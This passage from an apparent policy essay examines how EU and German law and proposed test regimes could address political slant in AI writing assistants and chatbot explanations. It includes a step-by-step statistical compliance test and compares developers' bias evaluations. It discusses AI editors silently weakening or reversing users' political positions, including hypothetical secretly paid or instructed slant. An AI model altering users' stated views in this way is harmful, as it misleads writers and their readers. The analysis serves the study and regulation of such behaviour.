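Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that neither an "improve" button nor X's explanations are explicitly intended to influence voting, but suggest that the act could apply if researchers established a causal link to voting behaviour. That seems too optimistic, because the classification depends on the provider's intent, as shown in its instructions, promotional material and technical documents. An ordinary writing assistant could therefore change some votes without being classified as high-risk.

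In the invented campaign, Rivera's supporters secretly pay a writing assistant's maker to weaken posts that favour Holt. The contract would be strong evidence that both the supporters and the company intended to influence votes. The company could reply that the product's instructions describe only a tool for better writing. An authority should not accept that defence, since it would let a company avoid the rule by hiding its purpose. But the definition relies on the company's own documents, which makes the case harder than it should be.

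### When AI text needs a label

Article 50 contains the AI Act's disclosure rules. The Commission approved draft guidelines on these rules on 20 July 2026, and its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes the guidelines as adopted. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission thinks authorities should apply the rules to edited text.

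The company that provides a text generator must mark its output in a form that software can read, and give others a way to detect the mark. Standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's text are exempt, including grammar correction, translation and minor polishing. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

This exception adds something like a fidelity test to EU law. A company that leaves its assistant's edits unmarked is relying on the claim that they make no substantial change, which an authority could check by comparing drafts with edited versions. The edits that turned posts against gun control into posts in favour of it would plainly fail. LinkedIn's new proofreading tool could qualify for the exception, but only if it preserves the writer's meaning.

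Marking everything would be an easy way to comply. A mark shows that AI changed the text but not which way the change slanted it, and ordinary readers won't see the mark unless their platform or a detection tool shows it to them. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and help readers recognise AI text, but Article 50 doesn't require this of a platform that only distributes other people's posts.

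A separate duty requires visible labels on AI-generated or AI-altered text that informs the public about matters of public interest. It applies to "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. A teacher who posts about AI in schools in her own time doesn't have to label the post, but if she sells training courses to schools and posts to attract clients, she is probably a deployer. Many LinkedIn posts are also written to attract clients, so the duty covers more of social media than the usual examples, newspapers and public bodies, suggest.

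She still wouldn't need a label if someone had reviewed the text and a person or organisation took editorial responsibility for it. Under the Commission's strict interpretation, the reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, including the facts, not just the spelling. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the review. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seldom changed AI-generated text, so many people who click "improve" would probably not meet this standard.

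Careful review may not remove a slant either. A reviewer can confirm every fact in a post without noticing that the assistant made it more favourable to gun control, especially if the shift is small. The post would then need no label even though AI had changed its position, but a label would not have told readers about the slant anyway.

X's explanations probably fall outside the labelling duty. The Commission says a news summary is not published text if it is available only to the user who asked a chatbot for it, and Grok's answer to someone who presses "Explain this post" seems similar. The answer would still need a machine-readable mark.

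Companies that break the Article 50 rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint.

### False promises to the writer

Tsirtsis and colleagues leave consumer law out of their legal argument, but it narrows the gap they describe. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims and omissions about a product's main characteristics, as well as hidden advertorials. If a company promises that its assistant will keep a writer's meaning, and the assistant often reverses it, the company has made a false claim about what the product does. An authority would also have to show that the claim was likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy or use the assistant. Like the FTC's rules, the directive does not require intent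 to deceive.

So slanting a user's text can be illegal in the EU if the company has promised not to do it. A small slant across many posts is harder to challenge on this ground, for the same reasons as under the FTC's rules.

The Commission has proposed replacing the directive. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would turn most of the existing rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their "economic behaviour".

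EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares this ban with Article 25 of the DSA, which already forbids manipulative interfaces on online platforms. The new ban would cover any business with an online interface, so it could apply to the assistant in a word processor. Under it, the Commission could add designs to a blacklist without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

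The reference to economic behaviour could make the proposal less useful against political slant. Choosing a writing assistant is an economic decision, but publishing a post about abortion usually isn't. If courts read the ban as covering any manipulation of consumers, a button that secretly changed users' political opinions might violate the ban. If they require an effect on economic behaviour, the ban would add little to the existing rule on misleading claims.

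The proposal's treatment of AI is also unsettled. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes new rules on manipulative design and on AI agents that act for people, but thinks the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call for closer scrutiny of whether it protects consumers well enough where AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The rules would not apply until 12 months after the final act enters into force, so they are unlikely to affect any writing assistant before 2028.

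### Paid political messages

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from or for political actors, and other messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, normally when someone has paid for them. Each advertisement needs a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, and a notice with details such as how much the sponsor paid. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target advertisements, and it bars most non-EU sponsors from political advertising in the three months before a vote.

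If Rivera's supporters paid for a separate message beside a user's draft, the message would clearly need a label. The rules are harder to apply when the payment only makes the user's own praise for Holt less warm, because the regulation does not cover political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, as the user is doing.

An authority could argue that the sponsor had paid to prepare a political message "by any means", even though a writer published it under her own name. That reading fits the regulation's purpose, since voters would otherwise never learn about the payment. But the labelling rules are written for identifiable advertisements. Readers would wrongly infer from a label on the whole post that the writer was part of the campaign, so the simplest remedy would again be to keep the paid material out of her text.

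Some of the largest platforms responded to the regulation by leaving the political advertising market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop showing political advertisements in the EU before the rules began to apply. In July 2025 Meta said it would do the same for political, electoral and social issue advertisements, and called the requirements unworkable. Both companies could afford to do this because they earn much less from these advertisements than from commercial ones.

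Their withdrawal removed a source of hidden political influence, but it also removed advertisements that voters could have recognised and traced to a sponsor. Campaigns still want to reach people on these platforms, and well-funded ones may look for less visible ways to do it. Makers of writing assistants could likewise stop helping with political posts, so Europe's more permissive rights law doesn't prevent companies from retreating as American broadcasters did.

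### Germany's rules for media intermediaries

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, has a rule against unequal treatment that doesn't require a regulator to define a balanced opinion. The treaty covers media intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, that select and present other people's journalism. Its duties for intermediaries apply to those that average at least a million users a month in Germany.

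The transparency duty requires an intermediary to publish the main criteria by which it selects, presents and ranks content, and to explain in understandable language how its algorithms work. The non-discrimination duty applies to intermediaries with particularly strong influence over whether people see journalistic content. These intermediaries may not systematically depart from their published criteria to favour or disfavour a publisher without an objective reason. They also may not use criteria that systematically and unfairly hinder a publisher. The media authorities of the German states enforce both duties.

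This approach can be used against designed slant. Suppose a company publishes a rule that its AI will summarize news articles faithfully, but secretly tells the model to make articles from left-wing newspapers sound weaker. A regulator could compare the company's treatment of each publisher with its published rule, without deciding which newspaper was right. An openly stated preference would be harder to challenge under this part of the duty, though the regulator could still argue that the preference itself was unfair.

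The treaty's non-discrimination duty protects publishers, not private people who ask for help with their posts, so it does not cover an "improve" button. X's "Explain this post" is a closer case, because Grok searches the web and chooses which sources to use. If it consistently ignored certain newspapers, those newspapers might have a claim. The pro-life lean in its answers would not be enough for a claim by itself, since an AI feature can favour one side of an issue while treating every publisher alike.

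### Enforcement and American pressure

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, about two years after opening formal proceedings. It found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about whether X had verified an account, that X's advertising database was inadequate, and that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Breaches like these are the easiest for the Commission to prove, because none of them required it to decide whether posts on X were politically balanced.

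The decision on blue ticks is a useful precedent for false promises about editing, because X broke the DSA's ban on deceptive interfaces by misleading users about what a feature meant. It is less useful against unintended slant that no promise covers. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, so the Commission could impose far larger penalties if a company keeps breaking the rules.

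American officials called the fine an attack on an American company and on free speech. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the DSA, from entering the United States, along with four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions if the EU continued to act against American technology firms.

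Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that EU rules would curb slant in this political climate, even if courts held that the rules applied. Political pressure did not stop the Commission from opening its investigation into Grok a month later, but it does give the Commission a reason to choose cases with clear evidence and widespread support, such as those involving sexualised images of real people. A fine for leaning toward one side of the abortion debate would be much easier to portray as censorship, and the Commission would have to defend it with an interpretation of "systemic risk" that even critics of the platforms consider uncertain.

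Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had also withdrawn from a voluntary commitment in the EU's code on disinformation. The platforms had promised to fund and work with an independent body that would give researchers access to data, which could have produced better evidence. The binding duty in Article 40 remains. X's obstruction of researchers may be the breach that matters most for AI slant, because outsiders can't show that a live editing tool is slanted if the platform keeps them from seeing what it does.

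## How a rule on AI slant could be built and tested

A regulator can test an AI edit for slant by comparing it with the writer's draft and checking whether it preserves the writer's position. The regulator doesn't have to decide who is right or how much space the other side deserves. To judge whether a programme was one-sided, FCC officials had to imagine a fair version to compare it with.

### Fidelity as a legal standard

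A law could require an editing tool to keep the position a text takes unless the writer asks for a change. The exception is necessary because people often want a stronger complaint or a softer apology. But a request to "make this more persuasive" only permits the tool to strengthen the case for the position the writer already holds.

Legislators would have to decide how much each kind of failure counts. Liu and colleagues count any change of position on their five-point scale as a failure, so turning "agree" into "agree strongly" counts as heavily as turning it into "disagree". They note that a measure could instead weight errors by distance. In a law, a reversal should count for much more than a change in strength, because it attributes to the writer an opinion they reject.

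The standard could cover unintended, designed and paid slant because it would not depend on intent. A company could break it unknowingly, so the first sanction should probably be an order to fix the tool, with fines for companies that don't. If only one company fixed its tool, it might lose customers, since writers in the tests by Röttger and colleagues liked the more faithful drafts less. A rule that bound all its competitors would remove most of that disadvantage.

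### Texts with no original to preserve

Fidelity is harder to judge when the user has written little. Röttger and colleagues measured how far AI changed readers' impressions of a writer on 20 scales from 0 to 100, including confidence and clarity as well as political extremity. The average change was 4.8 points when the AI rewrote a full paragraph and 6.0 when it "improved" one, but more than 10 when it worked from bullet points or only a rating of agreement. A fidelity standard is therefore easiest to apply where the distortion is smallest. Because a prompt like "write a post about gun control" contains no position to preserve, a tool could ask users to state theirs before it drafts, and a tester could check the draft against their answer.

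A summary of one article can be faithful to its author's position, but a summary of many people's views has no single position to follow. Suppose a tool summarises 100 public comments on a new road, 60 against and 40 in favour. Giving each side half the summary overstates the support, while a 60–40 split may leave out the minority's best argument. A regulator would have to choose between the two, and so make the judgement about balance that a fidelity rule was meant to avoid. X's "Explain this post" raises the same problem because Grok adds claims of its own.

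For such cases the best available goal may be partial neutrality. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a moderate position is still a position and that silence favours the stronger side. They still think developers can get closer to neutrality, and describe eight techniques with different drawbacks. A model can refuse to answer, which is clear but unhelpful, and biased if it refuses one side more often. It can avoid the question, for example by telling a user who asks how much of the budget schools should get that they now get 30%, but the user may take that figure as a recommendation. It can present every reasonable view, but somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and equal treatment may make weak claims more credible. A regulator would struggle to justify imposing one of these techniques on every product. It could more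 easily require each company to state its approach, and then test whether the company applies it to both sides.

### A compliance test, step by step

The editing experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues provide a template for testing an assistant on one topic.

1. The tester collects 200 posts for gun control and 200 against, matched so that both sides argue equally strongly.
2. The tester sends each post to the finished product with a fixed request, such as "Improve the following post". Models seldom produce the same edit twice, so Tsirtsis and colleagues used three versions of the request and collected five edits for each.
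3. Scorers rate the originals and edits from 0 to 1 without knowing which is which.
4. The tester subtracts each original's score from the average score of its edits, then averages the 400 differences to get the directional bias.
5. The tester compares the result with a tolerance that the regulator set in advance.

If the two sides' posts aren't matched, an assistant that treats both sides alike can look slanted. Suppose it moves every post a fifth of the way toward the midpoint, 0.5. If supporters' posts start at 0.9 and opponents' at 0.3, supporters' posts fall by 0.08 and opponents' rise by 0.04, which gives a directional bias of −0.02. If the groups start at 0.8 and 0.2, the shifts cancel out.

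Suppose the 400 differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then 0.2/√400, or 0.01, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.02 on either side of the average. Fifteen edits of each post make 6,000 edits, but edits of the same post are not independent. A tester who treated them as independent would report a standard error of about 0.003, which is far too small.

The regulator needs a tolerance because a large enough test will detect shifts too small to matter. If the tolerance is 0.02, an assistant with a measured bias of +0.05 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.07 fails. At +0.035, the interval runs from 0.015 to 0.055, which includes the tolerance, so the result is inconclusive. Testing 1,600 posts would halve the standard error, and an assistant with the same measured bias would then clearly fail.

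These examples assume that the regulator must prove the bias is too large. If the company had to prove that its bias was below 0.02, an assistant with no bias would pass the 400-post test only about 3% of the time, because the margin of error is almost as large as that limit. With 1,600 posts, it would pass about 96% of the time. Legislators who put the burden of proof on companies would need to require larger tests.

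Testing many topics also raises the risk of false alarms. If a regulator checks 13 topics for any shift, at the usual 5% level, an unslanted assistant will set off 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 false alarms on average. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 49%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of topics. With 400 posts per topic, a shift would then have to reach about 0.029, instead of 0.02, to count as significant. Averaging the topics would be a poor alternative, because shifts of +0.05 on gun control and −0.05 on the death penalty would cancel out.

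A fidelity rule also needs a measure of exaggeration. If an assistant moves supporters up by 0.08 and opponents down by 0.02, its directional bias is +0.03 and its average shift away from the midpoint is 0.05. If it moves both sides outward by 0.05, the directional bias is zero but the average outward shift is still 0.05. The tester should count reversals separately, since an average can hide them.

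### Who picks the topics and scores the texts

An official who can choose test topics freely can keep adding them until a company they dislike fails. The law could prevent this by specifying how topics are chosen, for example at random from the main parties' platforms. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a company test that took many of its topics from US party platforms.

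The choice of scorer can also change the result. When Liu and colleagues compared human and AI readers on one proposition, individual people's labels matched the human majority 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4's. The people's figure is inflated because their own votes helped to form the majority. But a scorer that rates mild views as strong ones, as GPT-5.4 did, could wrongly show that an assistant had exaggerated them.

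Two AI scorers can agree and both be wrong. In Anthropic's tests of political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for people in a similar exercise. They differed most over Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

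Ordinary readers seem the best judges of fidelity, because what matters is what they think the writer believes. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked members of the public to judge chatbot answers and found that users saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Having readers score everything would be expensive, so a regulator could have them score a sample and use a model for the rest, if the model's scores matched theirs.

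### Gaming, memory and updates

A company that knows the test posts could train its assistant to handle them well. Testers should therefore use new posts, send them from ordinary accounts, report any refusals, and publish the posts only afterwards.

Tests on new accounts can miss slant that depends on what a system remembers about its user. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans in five states put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers without knowing which were personalised. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Only 2 of 576 answers explicitly recommended how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The results are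 preliminary and the effect is small, but they show a weakness in testing for average slant. A personalised assistant that moved Democrats' posts left and Republicans' posts right by the same amount would have a directional bias of zero.

A test result is out of date once the company changes the model or its instructions, so a rule could require a new test after each significant change and unannounced checks in between.

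### What developers already publish

Anthropic has reported on political bias in each new model since February 2025. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing political perspectives. An AI grader checks whether both answers are equally detailed and helpful, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

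Later Claude models scored about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also named three outside groups that were reviewing how Claude handles political conversations and free expression. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

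OpenAI tested GPT-5 with about 500 questions, whose wording ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Bias scores were about 30% lower than for earlier models, and charged liberal questions produced the least objective answers. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and code. If one response in 100 is political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. The 500-question test excluded answers that relied on web search.

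Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's test measures how a model edits a user's own text, and a habit that helps when a model answers questions can do harm when it edits. Anthropic records how often answers acknowledge opposing views, but a model that added "critics disagree" to a user's post would change the user's argument. OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring fidelity in one respect, because it penalises answers that amplify the user's political stance.

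Anthropic publishes its test questions and grading instructions, so others can repeat its tests. It also publishes the system prompt for its own Claude app, but says that businesses building on the model can configure it to reflect their own values. A regulator therefore could not learn anything from the published prompt about another company's writing assistant that runs on Claude, and would have to test that product separately.

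Outside testers can reach different conclusions because they measure different things. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. None of the models clearly favoured one party, and most were near the middle. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender, although Grok 4 had been among the best on Anthropic's test. Differences in model version and country may explain part of this. The tests also differ, because Anthropic's measures whether a model serves both sides equally well on request, while the Swedish researchers looked at which side its texts took, so a model could do well on Anthropic's test and still lean to one side in the Swedish analysis.

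### Five designs compared

A fidelity standard is one of five ways to write a rule.

| Design | Slant it reaches | Evidence a regulator needs | How a hostile government could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity standard | All three kinds, but only in edits of a user's own text | Drafts, edited versions and scores | Punish only edits that weaken its supporters' posts |
| Label on edits, with the changes shown | Changes of any kind that a writer can notice in one post | The editing screen | Use public labels to discredit critics, or demand stored drafts |
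| Disclosure of steering aims | Designed and paid slant | Prompts, training instructions and contracts | Treat only its opponents' aims as ideological |
| Audits with researcher access | All three kinds, including in added context | The live product, its settings and some user data | Appoint loyal auditors and obtain private drafts |
| Balance mandate | All three kinds, including in added context | A list of topics and a definition of balance | Define its own view as the balanced one |

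Legislators could make selective enforcement of a fidelity standard harder by requiring the regulator to test both sides of every topic and publish all the results. Officials would still choose which companies to test, so the law should also set a testing schedule.

If an AI tool marked its changes, writers would see exactly which words it had altered, which may work better than the general warnings that failed in experiments. A regulator should enforce a labelling rule by inspecting the tool, because finished posts are unreliable evidence of AI editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found the word "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, but many people use that word without AI. To protect writers, the tool should show the changes in the editing window and not keep the drafts.

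If companies had to disclose their steering aims, a government could abuse the power to decide which aims count. It would therefore be safer to require companies to publish the exact instructions they give their AI systems than to require them to declare an ideology.

Audits can find all three kinds of slant but do not correct any of them. EU law already requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly audits. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) notes that some researchers studying those platforms struggled to get data or lost access to it. Appel therefore recommends stable access, adequate funding, permission to publish, and safe harbours, which are legal protections for legitimate research. Users could also donate their own data. For editing tools, volunteers could supply drafts and edited versions, so no researcher or official would need access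 to everyone's private writing. Giving universities in several countries the right to run audits would make it harder for one government to control the findings.

A balance mandate is the only one of the five that would let a government order a company to change one-sided context from Grok. It is also the easiest to abuse and the one an American court is least likely to uphold. A government that called its own immigration policy the centre could order every assistant to move toward that policy, and use the test for slant to enforce the order.

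### Whether competition is enough

Some critics of regulation would let the market deal with slant. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that regulators tend to overreact to new technology and that competition can reduce bias in chatbot output. Users can compare a chatbot with other chatbots, newspapers and other sources. Zhang opposes licensing and compulsory curation of training data, partly because they could weaken competition.

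Some evidence supports this view. The Swedish results suggest that people who dislike Grok's treatment of migration have alternatives. The Stanford Graduate School of Business also reports that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and that more users trusted the result. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to reduce slant.

The argument is weaker for editing. Fisher and colleagues include diversity among models as one route to neutrality, but it works only if the models differ. The editing models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions of writers by almost the same amount (8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points on average), and no two models produced significant distortions in opposite directions. Readers of an edited post also don't choose the assistant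 that edited it.

Writers choose their AI tools, but they can't avoid a slant they can't see. Zhang supports carefully designed transparency and audit requirements because they can help competition work. If auditors published each assistant's directional bias and reversal rate, customers could compare tools, and a company with a more faithful editor could advertise that.
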